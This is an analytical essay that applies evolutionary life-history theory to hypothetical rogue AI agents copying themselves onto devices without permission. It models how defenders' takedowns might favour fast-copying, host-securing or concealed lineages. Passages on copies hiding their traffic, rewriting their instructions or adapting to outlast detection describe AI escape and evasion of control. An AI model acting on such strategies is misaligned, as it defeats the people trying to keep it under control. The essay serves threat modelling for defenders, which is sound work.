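# Takedown pressure and the pace of copying in rogue AI populations

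## Death rates, life histories and rogue AI populations

Life-history theory studies how evolution shapes when an organism begins to breed, how much effort it puts into each round of offspring, and how long it lives. In *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, the biologist George Williams (1957) argued that animals with a high risk of death as adults should evolve to age faster. Many later readers have drawn a broader rule from this, that dangerous surroundings favour early and rapid reproduction. The rule bears on a computer security problem that may soon become practical. Suppose AI agents were running and copying themselves on machines they had no permission to use, and defenders (security teams, internet providers, the police) were trying to remove them. If the defenders removed copies faster, the surviving lineages might be the quickest copiers, the best hidden,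 or both, or they might just be a smaller sample of the same mixture as before.

A rogue AI population is a group of AI agents that run and copy themselves outside any person's or organisation's control. A copy is one running installation, and a lineage is a copy and all its descendants, with the traits they inherit. A takedown is the deliberate removal of copies or of the machines they run on. Nobody is known to have documented a rogue AI population. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, judges that AI systems have already broken into computers and broken out of the ones meant to hold them, but that full escape is still hypothetical. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, estimate that small models may be months away from replicating on cheap household devices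 such as off-brand TV boxes. The experts in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* broadly accepted that this could happen soon, but doubted that the threat would be as new as it sounds. For now, any claim about how rogue copies would evolve is therefore an inference from other things that multiply and die, such as wild animals, laboratory organisms and ordinary malware.

### The terms, in animals and in copies

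Extrinsic mortality is death from outside causes. Predation is the standard case, and biologists often cite flight as a defence against it, which may partly explain why bats outlive rodents of similar size. For a copy, extrinsic mortality covers takedowns and the ordinary loss of a host, such as when the owner of an infected TV box throws it away. Formal definitions are stricter, and many takedowns would not meet either of the following two. Dańko, Burger and Kozłowski (2017), in *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories*, count only risk that is independent of an organism's strategy of survival and reproduction, and so unavoidable. de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023), in *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, say the term typically means environmental hazards that stay constant throughout life.

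Pace of life means how early and how fast an individual reproduces, relative to how long it survives. Coho salmon spawn once and die, while steelhead trout in the same streams sometimes return to the sea and spawn again the following year. Among copies of a rogue AI, the fastest would start looking for new hosts as soon as it runs. A slow one would first secure the machine it is on and copy itself rarely.

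Senescence is a rise in the death rate, or a fall in reproduction, that comes with age and has internal causes. It begins well before old age. Williams pointed out that athletic records and life tables show it clearly among people in their thirties. The nearest counterpart in an AI copy would be a gradual internal decline, such as a disk filling with logs or working notes becoming cluttered.

Concealment, or crypsis, is any inherited trait that makes an individual less likely to be discovered, but usually also reduces its reproduction. The males of many animals have bright colours and long courtship displays that attract predators as well as mates. A duller male would be safer but would presumably father fewer young. Similarly, a rogue AI copy could keep its network traffic below the level that defenders notice, but it would then spread more slowly.

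Population regulation, also called density dependence, occurs when crowding lowers births or survival and so stops growth. In many species the young compete for places among the adults, and when the places are full, most of the young fail to get one. Crowding among AI copies might mean that most of the vulnerable devices already host a copy, which would harm new copies but not established ones. It might also mean that a large infection attracts defenders, who then remove old and new copies together. Which of these happens matters a good deal for the theory.

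### Williams's argument

Williams wanted to explain why animals deteriorate with age, given that a longer-lived individual should, other things being equal, leave more offspring. He proposed that some genes help early in life and do harm later. His hypothetical example is a gene that helps bone calcify during development but later calcifies the arteries. Whether such a gene spreads depends on how much of an individual's expected reproduction is still ahead when the benefit and the harm occur, and less is ahead when the harm occurs. This would be true even of an animal that never aged, because the chance of surviving to a given age is always lower for later ages.

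He wrote the selective value of a gene as a product:

W = (1 + m₁p₁)(1 + m₂p₂) …

Here m is the size of each effect, positive or negative, and p is the share of total expected reproduction on which it acts. A high death rate can favour genes that increase early reproduction, even if they make the body less durable. Suppose a gene raises reproductive success by 2 per cent from the start (p = 1) and lowers it by 10 per cent in later life. If later life holds 30 per cent of expected reproduction, W is 1.02 × 0.97, or about 0.99, and the gene declines. If predators kill so many adults that later life holds only 10 per cent, W is 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01, and the gene spreads.

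Williams's evidence came from comparing species. Active adult insects die at a rate of about ten per cent a day and live a few weeks at most. Adult humans in very primitive conditions probably never averaged more than ten per cent a year, and their maximum lifespan in years is about the same number as the insects' in days. Of 45 bird species with reliable age records, only the ostrich and the emu could not fly, and both were among the four with the shortest maximum lifespans, despite their size. Williams called this evidence favourable but "nowhere conclusive", which seems right. Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Senescence and a Reassessment of Williams' 'Extrinsic Mortality' Hypothesis*, add that comparative studies usually infer the risk of death from an animal's way of life without measuring it. They also reject Williams's reasoning because it leaves out the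 effect of deaths on population growth. Theorists have criticised the hypothesis for some thirty years, according to English and Nakagawa (2023) in *Getting old gracefully, and risk of dying before getting there*. De Vries and colleagues name three possible outcomes. Higher extrinsic mortality favours faster lives in the Williams pattern, changes nothing in the null result, and favours slower lives in the anti-Williams pattern.

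For a rogue copy, the equivalent of building a durable body would be work such as closing the security hole it entered through or arranging to restart after a reboot. This work helps only if the copy is still running later. Heavier takedowns make that less likely, so by Williams's reasoning selection would favour copies that skip this work and spread instead. Concealment fits the argument less well, because the argument assumes that an individual's life will be short whatever it does, and the purpose of concealment is to lengthen that life.

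### Three claims under one name

Readers of Williams often treat three claims as one: that high mortality favours earlier reproduction, that it favours greater reproductive effort (a larger share of resources for offspring and a smaller one for upkeep), and that it favours faster senescence. Williams set out to establish only the claim about senescence. According to Dańko, Burger and colleagues (2018), in *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*, biologists usually take that claim to mean that ageing starts sooner or proceeds faster. Shokhirev and Johnson (2014), in *Effects of Extrinsic Mortality on the Evolution of Aging*, state the classical prediction differently, as shorter lifespans and earlier peak fertility. The phrase "live fast, die young" covers all of these.

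One of these claims can be true without the others. An animal could start breeding a year earlier without putting more into each brood, and a species could put all its effort into one large brood late in life. Effort and senescence are plausibly linked, though, and the later models of de Vries and colleagues include this link by letting organisms escape ageing if they reproduce at a lower rate. The claims about timing and effort matter most for rogue AI. Earlier reproduction would mean a shorter gap between a copy's start and its first offspring, and greater effort would mean that the copy spent a larger share of its computing time on spreading. Faster senescence may have no counterpart in rogue AI.

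Moorad and colleagues stress that a short life is not the same thing as fast ageing, but data from a real takedown campaign could easily lead someone to confuse the two. If the only cause of death is a constant risk Δm in each unit of time, the mean lifespan is 1/(1 − e^(−Δm)). Copies would last ten and a half days on average at a risk of 0.1 a day, and about two and a half at 0.5 a day, with no inherited difference between the two cases. If the average life of a copy fell after defenders stepped up removals, that would show that the removals worked, but not whether the copies had evolved.

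### What selection needs

Takedowns can cause natural selection in a population only if the population meets certain conditions. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich take these from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, the variation affects how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits concerned. None of these conditions requires DNA, so software can meet them.

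Rogue AI populations may lack the variation that natural selection requires. Digital copying can be nearly free of error, and Zhou and Freeman note that an AI worm could re-download its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) from a public hub. A copy that did so would start from the same file as its parent. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they reproduce without any source of mutation. When all the copies are identical, selection cannot favor some over others, and defenders who remove nine in ten of them face a tenth as many copies, otherwise unchanged. Williams made the equivalent point about plants and flatworms that reproduce by cloning. A clone counts as a single individual to natural selection, however many separate bodies it has, and those bodies are its expendable parts.

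Variation could still enter if different people released different agents, or if copies rewrote their own instructions or left notes for their successors. According to *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an account of the Anthropic study by the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, the researchers had successive instances of a small model try to set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware, and each instance inherited notes on what the previous one had tried. Such notes can pass a working trick down a lineage, but copies could also easily share them between lineages. Boudry and Friederich argue that this sideways transfer mixes the lines of descent until selection loses its effect.

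Boudry and Friederich also raise the deeper problem of foresight. A sufficiently capable agent could work out why related copies had disappeared and deliberately change its behaviour, without any selection through differences in survival. A rogue population might therefore copy itself faster or become stealthier after a wave of takedowns for reasons that life-history theory does not cover. They do accept that AI systems which "go feral", reproducing autonomously and competing without human supervision, could undergo truly Darwinian selection. The biological evidence is most relevant to such systems, and to copies too limited to plan their way around defenders.

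### Where copies differ from organisms

A rogue AI copy need not age. Williams's theory predicts senescence only where there is a soma, meaning a body that is essential for reproduction but passes no part of itself to the offspring. The difference between having a soma and lacking one can be slight. The flatworm *Stenostomum* reproduces by dividing crosswise, and the zoologist Tracy Sonneborn kept most lines of successive tail ends going for long periods, but lines of successive head ends, which retain most of the old specialised tissue, all died out. A rogue copy would resemble the head end only if its installation accumulated damage that a fresh one lacks, and even then a clean restart might fix it. Williams distinguished machines from organisms on the ground that machines are easily repaired.

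A copy also has no fixed age at maturity. An animal has to grow before it can breed, and growing for longer can let it produce more offspring. An old carp, for example, may produce ten times as many eggs as a newly mature one. A copy is complete from the start, so it has to wait only as long as it takes to find another host, move or download the weights, and get the model running there. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies on household devices to double over a period of days. Faster hardware would presumably shorten that. A copy seems to have nothing to gain by waiting, unless it uses the time to explore the local network.

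Death is also less final for a rogue AI than for an animal. After a defender wipes a device, the same agent may start again from a backup or a public download. The turquoise killifish, which lives in temporary pools, is partly similar, in that the adults die when the pool dries out but the young survive in a dormant stage. A takedown that leaves the stored weights untouched is more like a dry season than an extinction. This makes death rates harder to interpret, since a lineage with no running copies today may have some next week.

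### Three kinds of removal

But if a rogue population does vary and pass on its traits, the effect of a takedown campaign depends on which copies it removes. Some removals affect all copies alike, as when an owner unplugs a TV box without knowing what is running on it, or a provider resets a randomly chosen batch of devices. These removals come closest to extrinsic mortality in the strict sense, the case theorists have argued about most. Moorad and colleagues hold that such deaths leave selection unchanged, while de Vries and colleagues find that the answer depends on how crowding regulates the population.

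Other takedown methods mainly remove copies of certain ages. A monthly scan is more likely to catch copies that stay on a machine for a long time, because it misses any that arrive, reproduce and stop between scans. A filter that blocks suspicious installations removes copies in their first minutes. Even if the two methods removed the same number of copies in a year, there is no reason to expect the same kinds of copies to survive.

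Removal may also depend on an individual's own condition or behaviour. In *Interaction Mortality*, Wensink, Wrycza and Baudisch (2014) model deaths in which an organism's internal state determines whether an outside threat kills it, and they find that almost any rate of senescence can then evolve in any environment. In *Predation by Bears Drives Senescence in Natural Populations of Salmon*, Carlson, Hilborn and colleagues (2007) tagged breeding sockeye salmon in six wild populations and compared how fast the fish deteriorated with both the number of salmon that bears killed and the extent to which the killing depended on the condition of the fish.

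A rogue copy's behaviour would often determine whether it is removed. An alarm triggered by bursts of network scanning detects fast copiers first, so the removals that follow select against fast copying, and a copy that spreads slowly may outlast the campaign. A single campaign could easily combine all three kinds of removal by seizing servers that hold every sort of copy, running periodic scans that reach long-established copies, and using alarms that catch noisy ones. The total number of removals would then be a poor guide to the campaign's effect on the pace of copying.

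## Theory of removal that strikes all copies alike

Suppose an internet provider resets a random tenth of the household devices on its network every week. A short piece of algebra shows why this added risk makes no difference to which copies do best in a population that is growing freely. This contradicts Williams's reasoning, which implies that the risk should favour copies that reproduce early.

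### The null result

Biologists usually compare life histories with the Euler–Lotka equation, which links the growth rate of a lineage to the ages at which its members die and reproduce:

1 = Σ e^(−rx) l(x) b(x)

Here x is age, l(x) is the chance that a newborn survives to age x, and b(x) is the average number of offspring that a survivor produces at that age. The sum runs over all ages, and the growth rate r is the value that makes the sum equal 1. Once its mix of ages has settled, the lineage multiplies by e^r in each unit of time, so it grows if r is positive and shrinks if r is negative. In a growing lineage, the factor e^(−rx) gives less weight to late offspring than to early ones, because the descendants of early offspring have had longer to multiply.

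Now add an extra death rate m that is the same for every individual at every age. (The provider's weekly reset of one device in ten corresponds to an m of about 0.105 a week.) The chance of escaping the new risk up to age x is e^(−mx), so the equation becomes

1 = Σ e^(−(r + m)x) l(x) b(x)

This is the old equation with r + m in place of r. As Dańko and colleagues point out, r must therefore fall by exactly m for every strategy. If one type of copy grew at 1.2 a week and another at 0.9, a removal rate of 0.5 would leave them at 0.7 and 0.4, and the first would still outgrow the second by the same margin.

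The result extends beyond the timing of reproduction. Moorad and colleagues prove that, in a population growing at a steady rate, age-independent mortality leaves selection unchanged for any trait it does not itself alter. Wensink, Caswell and Baudisch (2016) add in *The rarity of survival to old age does not drive the evolution of senescence* that selection against death weakens with age even in an imaginary population where nobody dies. The scarcity of old individuals therefore cannot be the basic reason that selection weakens with age.

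De Vries and colleagues illustrate the null result with an imaginary bat and mouse. Both have five offspring each time they breed. A mouse has a 20 per cent chance of surviving to its first breeding, and a slow-ageing mouse has the same chance of surviving from there to a second. For the bat, both chances are 60 per cent. Fast-ageing animals of either species die after breeding once. A longer life has no drawback in this example, so the species differ only in survival.

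| | Mouse | Bat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving to each breeding | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lifetime output, fast-ageing | 1 | 3 |
| Lifetime output, slow-ageing | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Growth per season, fast-ageing | × 1 | × 3 |
| Growth per season, slow-ageing | × 1.17 | × 3.51 |

The chance of a second breeding raises the growth rate by 17 per cent in both bats and mice, so bats gain no more than mice from ageing slowly. This is true even though that chance raises a bat's lifetime output by 60 per cent and a mouse's by only 20 per cent. Bats are three times as likely to reach the second breeding, but their population also grows three times as fast, which cancels the advantage because a late offspring adds less to growth when the population is growing faster. Among slow-ageing bats, the descendants of an early offspring end up 3.51 times as numerous as those of an offspring born one season later, compared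 with 1.17 times among mice.

### Why crowding changes the answer

A hundred bats that tripled every season would number nearly six million after ten seasons. Such growth cannot continue indefinitely, and de Vries and colleagues stress that it can slow only if birth or death rates change. The effect of extrinsic mortality depends on whether growth slows because fewer young are born or because more individuals die.

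In a population of constant size r is zero, so the discount on late offspring disappears. What remains of the sum is lifetime output:

R0 = Σ l(x) b(x)

An extra death rate m does not cancel out of this expression. It multiplies the offspring produced at age x by e^(−mx), so it reduces late reproduction more than early reproduction. Dańko and colleagues explain that if crowding lowers fertility equally at all ages, or kills juveniles, and the population is stable, selection favours the strategy with the highest R0. If crowding lowers survival equally at all ages, selection favours the strategy with the highest r, as it does without crowding. Both measures are calculated from the birth and death rates of an uncrowded population. Many real populations fit neither case, and biologists then have to work out whether a rare newcomer could increase among the established type.

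A made-up example shows how much this matters for copies. A fast copy makes 6 new copies when it is one week old and then stops copying. A slow copy spends longer securing its host, makes 20 new copies when it is two weeks old, and then stops. Defenders remove both types at the same rate, m per week.

While vulnerable devices are plentiful, r is ln 6 − m, or 1.79 − m, for the fast type and (ln 20)/2 − m, or 1.50 − m, for the slow type. The fast type therefore grows faster at every m. In four weeks, fast copies go through four generations and slow copies through two, so the ratio of fast to slow copies rises by a factor of 6⁴/20², or 3.24, whether defenders remove hardly any copies or most of them.

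Heavy removal could still eliminate the slow lineages first. At m = 1.6 the slow type shrinks while the fast type continues to grow, and eventually only fast copies would be left. The fast copies were already displacing the slow ones at the same relative rate before the campaign began, though an observer might wrongly conclude that the campaign had bred faster copies.

If nearly every vulnerable device holds a copy, a new copy can start only where a place has come free. If both types are equally likely to find a free place, the type with the higher lifetime output wins. That output is 6e^(−m) for the fast type and 20e^(−2m) for the slow type. At m = 0.5 these are 3.64 and 7.36, so slow copies win. Once slow copies fill the available hosts, only one new copy in 7.36 finds a place, and a fast copy leaves about half a successor on average. At m = 1.5 the outputs are 1.34 and 0.996, so fast copies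 win. The switch comes at m = 1.20, when defenders remove 70 per cent of copies every week. The provider in the opening example would be far from that rate.

If crowding instead raises every copy's death rate by the same amount, fast copies again outcompete slow ones at every m. They multiply until removal and crowding together bring the death rate to 1.79 a week, at which slow copies decline. When defenders raise m from 0.5 to 1.5, the population shrinks and the death rate from crowding falls from 1.29 to 0.29, so the average copy lasts as long as before.

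Even when hosts are scarce, uniform removal can speed up copying only to a limited extent. At removal rates above 1.79, the fast type dies out too. Just below that rate, the population is so sparse that crowding hardly matters, and ranking the types by r or by R0 gives the same winner. Uniform removal can at most restore the selection for speed that acted on the copies when they first spread.

### Ten ways to limit a population

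The bats and mice gained longer lives without any trade-off. De Vries and colleagues next added a trade-off and simulated ten forms of crowding. In each, two types of organism compete. The slow type never ages, so it faces only the extrinsic death rate. The fast type faces the same extrinsic rate plus an internal one that rises exponentially, from about 0.05 a year at age one to 1 a year at age four, but it usually has more offspring.

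For each form of crowding, the simulations give a threshold fecundity, the lowest number of offspring a year at which the slow type can still beat the fast type. If the threshold rises with extrinsic mortality, danger makes a slow life harder to sustain, as Williams predicted. A flat threshold is the null result, and a falling one is the anti-Williams pattern. The simulations repeat the comparison for fast types with 1, 0.75 and 0.5 offspring a year.

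Nine of the ten forms combine one of three targets of crowding with one of three kinds of timing. Crowding may take effect suddenly once the population passes a limit, suddenly but at random with a probability that rises with numbers, or steadily more as numbers rise. In the tenth form, adults hold territories and a juvenile needs a vacant one to survive.

| What crowding harms | Sudden form | Steady form | Threshold as extrinsic mortality rises | Pattern |
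|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival at every age | 90 per cent of all individuals die | Everyone's survival falls | Flat | Null |
| Survival of adults | The oldest age groups die | Parents' survival after breeding falls | Falls | Anti-Williams |
| Births or recruitment | Nobody reproduces that year | Fecundity falls, or juveniles compete for territories | Rises | Williams |

The direction of the result depended on what the crowding affected, never on its timing. This matters for takedowns, which often come in waves. The three patterns also appeared when the researchers replaced their ageing curve with one based on cancer development, in which an organism dies after several random "hits". They do not claim that the ten cases rule out a different result in other comparisons.

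Both types in the simulations also start reproducing at the same age, one year, and the fast type gains by having more offspring each year. The ten scenarios are therefore evidence about the trade-off between fertility and durability, and only indirect evidence about whether copies would start copying sooner. The made-up example of fast and slow copies covers timing, but it has just two strategies and uses arbitrary numbers.

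### How more removal can favour slower lives

The anti-Williams result is hard to believe at first. If crowding kills only adults and few individuals die from outside causes, most of the young survive and the population becomes dense. Adults then have to die at a high rate for numbers to hold steady. Crowding will probably kill an adult soon, so a body that could last for decades is of little use to it.

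When a predator removes individuals of every age at the same rate, more of the young die, the population thins out, and fewer adults die from crowding. The predator adds the same risk for everyone, but only the adults have an old risk reduced. Their prospects improve relative to those of the young, so a body that can go on breeding is useful more often. De Vries and colleagues point out that when extrinsic mortality is high, a larger share of deaths comes from causes that strike all ages alike and a smaller share from causes that strike the old.

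Another made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Each fast copy makes one new copy at one week old and another at two weeks, if it is still running, and then fails. If 90 per cent of copies survive their first week, the population is steady only when crowding cuts second-week survival to 11 per cent. If heavier removal lowers first-week survival to 70 per cent, second-week survival must be 43 per cent. To compete, a slow copy that never fails on its own would need to make 0.99 new copies a week under the lighter removal, but only 0.82 under the heavier.

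De Vries and colleagues admit that their version of this case is hard to interpret because it requires an organism that does not age but becomes more vulnerable to crowding as it gets older. Software fits this description better. A copy may work as well after six months as on its first day, but have left six months of traces in the logs that make it easier to find.

### The dispute over Williams's prediction

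The two sides of the dispute agree on much of the mathematics. In 1993 the ecologist Peter Abrams set out three results. Age-independent mortality has no effect on selection for senescence in a population that grows exponentially. In a stable population where crowding is equally severe at all ages, such mortality favours faster senescence if crowding reduces fertility, and has no effect if crowding reduces survival. Other kinds of crowding can produce more complicated outcomes. Abrams and the mathematician Troy Day restate these results in *Density Dependence, Senescence, and Williams' Hypothesis*, a reply to Moorad and colleagues. They are defending their own earlier work, but they also supply a model small enough for a reader to check.

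In that model an organism lives for at most two years. Its internal chance of surviving to age one is x, and its chance of surviving from there to age two is 1 − x, so a higher x means a steeper decline. Outside causes multiply both chances by the same number, p. Suppose the organism has 1 offspring at age one and 9 at age two. In free growth the best x is 0.6, whatever the value of p. If crowding reduces fertility by the same proportion at both ages, the best value becomes

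x = 1/2 + b₁/(2b₂p)

where b₁ and b₂ are the numbers of offspring at each age without crowding. As p falls, x rises, as Williams predicted. The change is small, however: when p drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the best x goes from 0.562 to 0.569. If crowding reduces survival equally at both ages, the best x is 0.6 again and p no longer matters.

The demographer Hal Caswell concluded in 2007, and again with Esther Shyu in 2017, that age-independent mortality never affects senescence. Day and Abrams trace the conflict to Caswell and Shyu's definition, which counts crowding as age-independent only if it scales every birth and survival rate in the standard population table by the same factor. In the two-age model, this is equivalent to crowding that acts on survival alone, for which Abrams had also found no effect. Nobody had made a mistake, but the definition excluded the case in which Williams is right.

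Moorad and colleagues claimed more broadly in 2019 that regulation by crowding cannot by itself change selection, and that added mortality must differ between ages to have any effect. The two-age model appears to refute this. In their reply, *George C. Williams' problematic model of selection and senescence* (2020), Silvertown, Moorad and Promislow say that "extrinsic mortality" can mean either the direct effect of a new hazard, before the population responds, or its total effect, after any change in crowding has altered births and deaths. When crowding limits fertility, a hazard that kills all ages equally also raises the fertility of the survivors, so its total effect is more than added mortality. Silvertown and colleagues accept that Day and Abrams are correct about direct effects but maintain that their own claim is correct about total effects, so the disagreement is partly about what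 "extrinsic mortality" means.

De Vries and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with an imaginary experiment. A researcher kills a fixed share of a population, and the survivors have more room and live longer. The overall death rate ends up where it started, and senescence does not evolve. She could conclude that extrinsic mortality has no effect or that her treatment failed to raise mortality, and De Vries and colleagues see merit in both readings. For takedowns, it is more practical to count the removals themselves as extrinsic mortality, as the first reading does, because defenders can decide how many copies to remove but not how the remaining population will respond.

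Some of the disagreements are mathematical. Moorad and colleagues object to models that hold the population constant, because even a stable population spends much of its time rising or falling. Day and Abrams answer that the Euler–Lotka equation applies only to a population with a settled age structure and a steady rate of growth or decline, so calculations based on it cannot describe fluctuations. Their point seems sound, although it also limits their own model. The sudden forms of crowding simulated by de Vries and colleagues produce large fluctuations, and all three patterns persist through them.

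In 2018 Jack da Silva claimed, contrary to Caswell, that Williams's prediction always holds when crowding limits a population. Day and Abrams argue that his analysis sets growth to zero without including the crowding that brought it there, so it misses the cases where crowding cancels the effect. The ten simulations support Day and Abrams on this point, since crowding limits all ten populations and only four follow Williams's prediction.

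Dańko and colleagues take a middle position. They agree that the prediction is not a general law, but they think crowding that reduces survival equally at every age must be rare in nature, so the null result should be rare too. In a model they describe, crowding can range from affecting only juveniles to affecting all ages equally. As it spreads to older ages, organisms evolve to mature earlier and devote fewer resources to repair, and extrinsic mortality has less influence on both traits. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the many Williams-like patterns among real species may be indirect evidence that crowding usually harms the young. This is reasonable, but other causes could produce the same patterns. English and Nakagawa, who recommended the paper for PCI Evolutionary Biology, note that how crowding acts is often hard to measure in the field.

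Researchers still disagree about how much credit Williams deserves. Day and Abrams call his reasoning "absolutely correct" in an important sense, because late reproduction does lose more to added mortality once growth has stopped. Silvertown and colleagues would replace his model entirely with W. D. Hamilton's 1966 model, which measures selection at a given age by the share of newborns whose parents survived to that age. In *Does extrinsic mortality accelerate the pace of life?*, André and Rousset (2020) reject the common explanation that a dangerous life leaves little time to reproduce. They find that extrinsic mortality can affect the pace of life, but only through its effect on competition in a crowded population. This finding matters most for rogue AI, because it means that a high removal rate alone is not enough to predict faster copying.

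### What crowding would mean for rogue copies

Any account of how crowding would limit a rogue AI population is a guess. Early in an outbreak, there would probably be no crowding because vulnerable devices would be plentiful. Lineages would compete on growth rate, so fast copying would have an advantage from the start. Takedowns that struck all copies alike would shrink the population or slow its growth without increasing that advantage.

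Later, new copies might find no free hosts. This is closest to the territorial case, provided that an established copy can keep newcomers off its device. Slow copies that secure their hosts could then do well, because they keep hosts that are hard to get. Uniform takedowns would shorten their stay and free up hosts for others, so heavier removal would favour faster copying, as in the Williams pattern. The number of vulnerable devices would affect how many copies there were but not which type won. If newcomers could evict established copies, however, crowding would harm the established ones and the prediction could reverse.

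Crowding might instead endanger every copy. A large outbreak could prompt a manufacturer to send an update that wipes a random share of its devices, or slow home networks so much that owners replace their equipment. The null result would then apply, and lineages would again compete on growth rate. Some takedown campaigns would also be crowding of this kind. If defenders do more when there are more copies, their removals help limit the population rather than act as a fixed outside death rate. Such a campaign might keep an outbreak small indefinitely without removing the advantage that fast copying has in free growth.

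Repeated mass takedowns with long gaps between them could have a similar result. Dańko and colleagues argue that regular crashes followed by regrowth select for rapid growth and short generations. In populations that crowding normally keeps stable, they expect the regrowth after a crash to be too brief to change the direction of evolution. They also report theoretical work in which any fall in population size favours shorter-lived strategies over others with the same lifetime output. A single large takedown could therefore temporarily favour faster copies when types are closely matched, even if it removed every type in equal proportion.

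The anti-Williams pattern would require crowding that endangers only long-established copies. This could happen if a large outbreak led defenders to search old logs, which would show traces of copies that had been running for months but not of one that arrived yesterday. If those searches were what limited the population, additional random removals would shrink it and make the searches less frequent. Long-established copies would benefit more from that than new ones, so slower copying could spread. This is the least likely case, because the searches would have to limit the population by themselves while free hosts were still available.

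Random resets might leave the favoured pace of copying unchanged while the copies were spreading, and then favour faster copying once the hosts were full. They would not favour concealment at either stage, since a hidden copy is as likely to be removed as a conspicuous one. If hiding slows a copy's reproduction, uniform removal would leave hidden copies at a disadvantage.

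## Theory of removal that depends on age, speed or visibility

Most takedowns remove only the copies that defenders find, so selection acts directly on whatever makes copies easier to find. Unlike uniform removal, such takedowns can therefore change the pace of copying that selection favours, even while a population is growing freely.

### Removal by age

Biologists worked out much of the theory of age-specific risk in the 1970s. According to *Selection for Optimal Life Histories*, the best life history maximises, at every age, the offspring expected at that age plus all the offspring expected later. Breeding harder now usually means fewer offspring later, so the best reproductive effort at any age depends on how many offspring can still be expected. If predators kill mainly older adults, few offspring can be expected after the dangerous age, and selection favours putting more into reproduction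 before it. Hirshfield and Tinkle (1975), in *Natural selection and the evolution of reproductive effort*, likewise expect high effort where outside causes kill many adults, but hold that juvenile survival has no direct effect on effort. This makes sense in a population of constant size, because a threat to newborns lowers the value of this year's offspring and next year's in the same proportion.

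Madhav Gadgil and William Bossert in 1970, and Richard Law in 1979, also modelled how mortality shapes life histories. De Vries and colleagues list Gadgil and Bossert's paper among those in which a risk that is equal at all ages leaves senescence unchanged. In that framework, predators affect senescence only if they kill animals of some ages more than others.

In the earlier example, fast copies make 6 offspring at one week old and slow copies make 20 at two weeks. Suppose defenders need exactly 1.5 weeks to investigate each infection, and then remove it. Fast copies have finished copying by then, so the removals don't slow the growth of their lineages. Slow copies are removed before they copy, so they leave no offspring, and would leave none even if they could make 2,000. An investigation that took 2.1 weeks would harm neither type, and one that took six days would wipe out both. Faster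 investigations therefore make no difference to a lineage until the delay is shorter than the age at which its members copy.

Real investigations would miss some copies, but even partial success can determine which type wins when hosts are full. At a uniform removal rate of 0.5 a week, slow copies were ahead, with a lifetime output of 7.36 against 3.64 for fast copies. If investigators also catch 51 per cent of copies at the age of 1.5 weeks, the slow copy's output drops to 3.61 and the fast type wins. With uniform removal alone, the rate had to reach 70 per cent a week for the fast type to win.

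Removing young copies can have the opposite effect. Suppose a filter stops half of all new copies in their first minutes. While hosts are plentiful, the fast type then grows at ln 3, or 1.10 a week, and the slow type at (ln 10)/2, or 1.15, before any other losses. The slow type now grows faster, although it was well behind without the filter, because each generation has to pass the filter once and a fast lineage goes through two generations in the time a slow one takes to go through one. The slow type overtakes the fast one when the filter stops more than 44 per cent of new copies, whatever the rate of uniform removal. If hosts are full, the filter halves the lifetime output of both types and their ranking stays the same, which is consistent with Hirshfield and Tinkle's rule.

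A young individual may also be able to shorten the dangerous period. *The Role of Size-Specific Predation in the Evolution and Diversification of Prey* (Day, Abrams and Chase, 2002) models a prey species in which only small individuals are vulnerable to a predator. Prey that grow quickly reach safety sooner but have fewer offspring while small. An individual's expected number of offspring is the number it produces while small, plus its chance of becoming large multiplied by the number it would produce then. *Helisoma* snails appear to adjust their growth within a single lifetime. In an experiment by Chase, snails that sensed a high risk to small individuals put more energy into growth and less into early reproduction.

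Day and colleagues object that earlier models, including Law's, treated predation as a fixed source of death. In their model, the outcome depends on whether the number of predators responds to the number of prey. If the number of predators stays constant, selection favours a single strategy, and a richer food supply does not change it. If predators multiply when they eat well, a richer food supply favours faster growth into safety, and the prey may split into two coexisting types, one that grows quickly and one that breeds while small. Security teams that expand after a rise in incidents are more like the second kind of predator. A long campaign against rogue copies could then leave two kinds of lineage, one that copies itself while still exposed and one that establishes itself before copying, although nothing in the model corresponds closely to software.

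Overlapping threats complicate the prediction further. Gårdmark et al. study age-specific harvesting of a species that also has natural predators. They warn that the species' response becomes much harder to predict if its evolution changes how it interacts with those predators. A rogue population would probably face several defenders at once, and a change that helped copies escape one of them might expose them to another.

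### When poor condition raises the risk

Predators often kill the weakest animals first. Studies of wolves have repeatedly found that very young, very old and debilitated prey are at the greatest risk. If physical decline makes an animal easier to catch, adding predators makes that decline more dangerous. Abrams suggested in 1993 that slower senescence should evolve in such cases, but did not analyse them in detail.

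Williams and Day (2003), in *Antagonistic Pleiotropy, Mortality Source Interactions, and the Evolutionary Theory of Senescence*, supplied the analysis. (This is Paul Williams, not the George Williams of the 1957 hypothesis.) They write the death rate at each age as a sum of four terms:

μ = a₁h + a₂d + a₃s + a₄ds

Here h is a hazard that ignores the individual's condition, d is a hazard that depends on it, and s is how far the individual has deteriorated by that age. The constants a₁ to a₄ turn these quantities into death rates. The last term, which most earlier theory left out, makes the same hazard deadlier to an individual in poor condition.

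An increase in d has two opposite effects. Fewer individuals survive to each age, which weakens selection against decline at that age, much as George Williams argued. But any decline does more harm to those that do survive, which strengthens selection. The second effect tends to outweigh the first early in life, and the reverse tends to hold later. Williams and Day therefore expect that greater danger will often favour bodies that hold up well at first and then fail quickly. They call this more abrupt senescence, rather than simply faster or slower senescence.

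Their numerical examples show that this is only a tendency. They modelled an imaginary organism with ten age classes and a trait that increased its first brood but started a decline at some later age. With some parameter values, more danger favoured a greater decline whatever the age at which it started. With others, it favoured a smaller decline throughout. With a third set, it favoured a smaller decline if the decline began by the sixth age class and a greater one if it began later. George Williams's prediction was more likely to hold when the cost came long after the benefit, or when senescence was already rapid.

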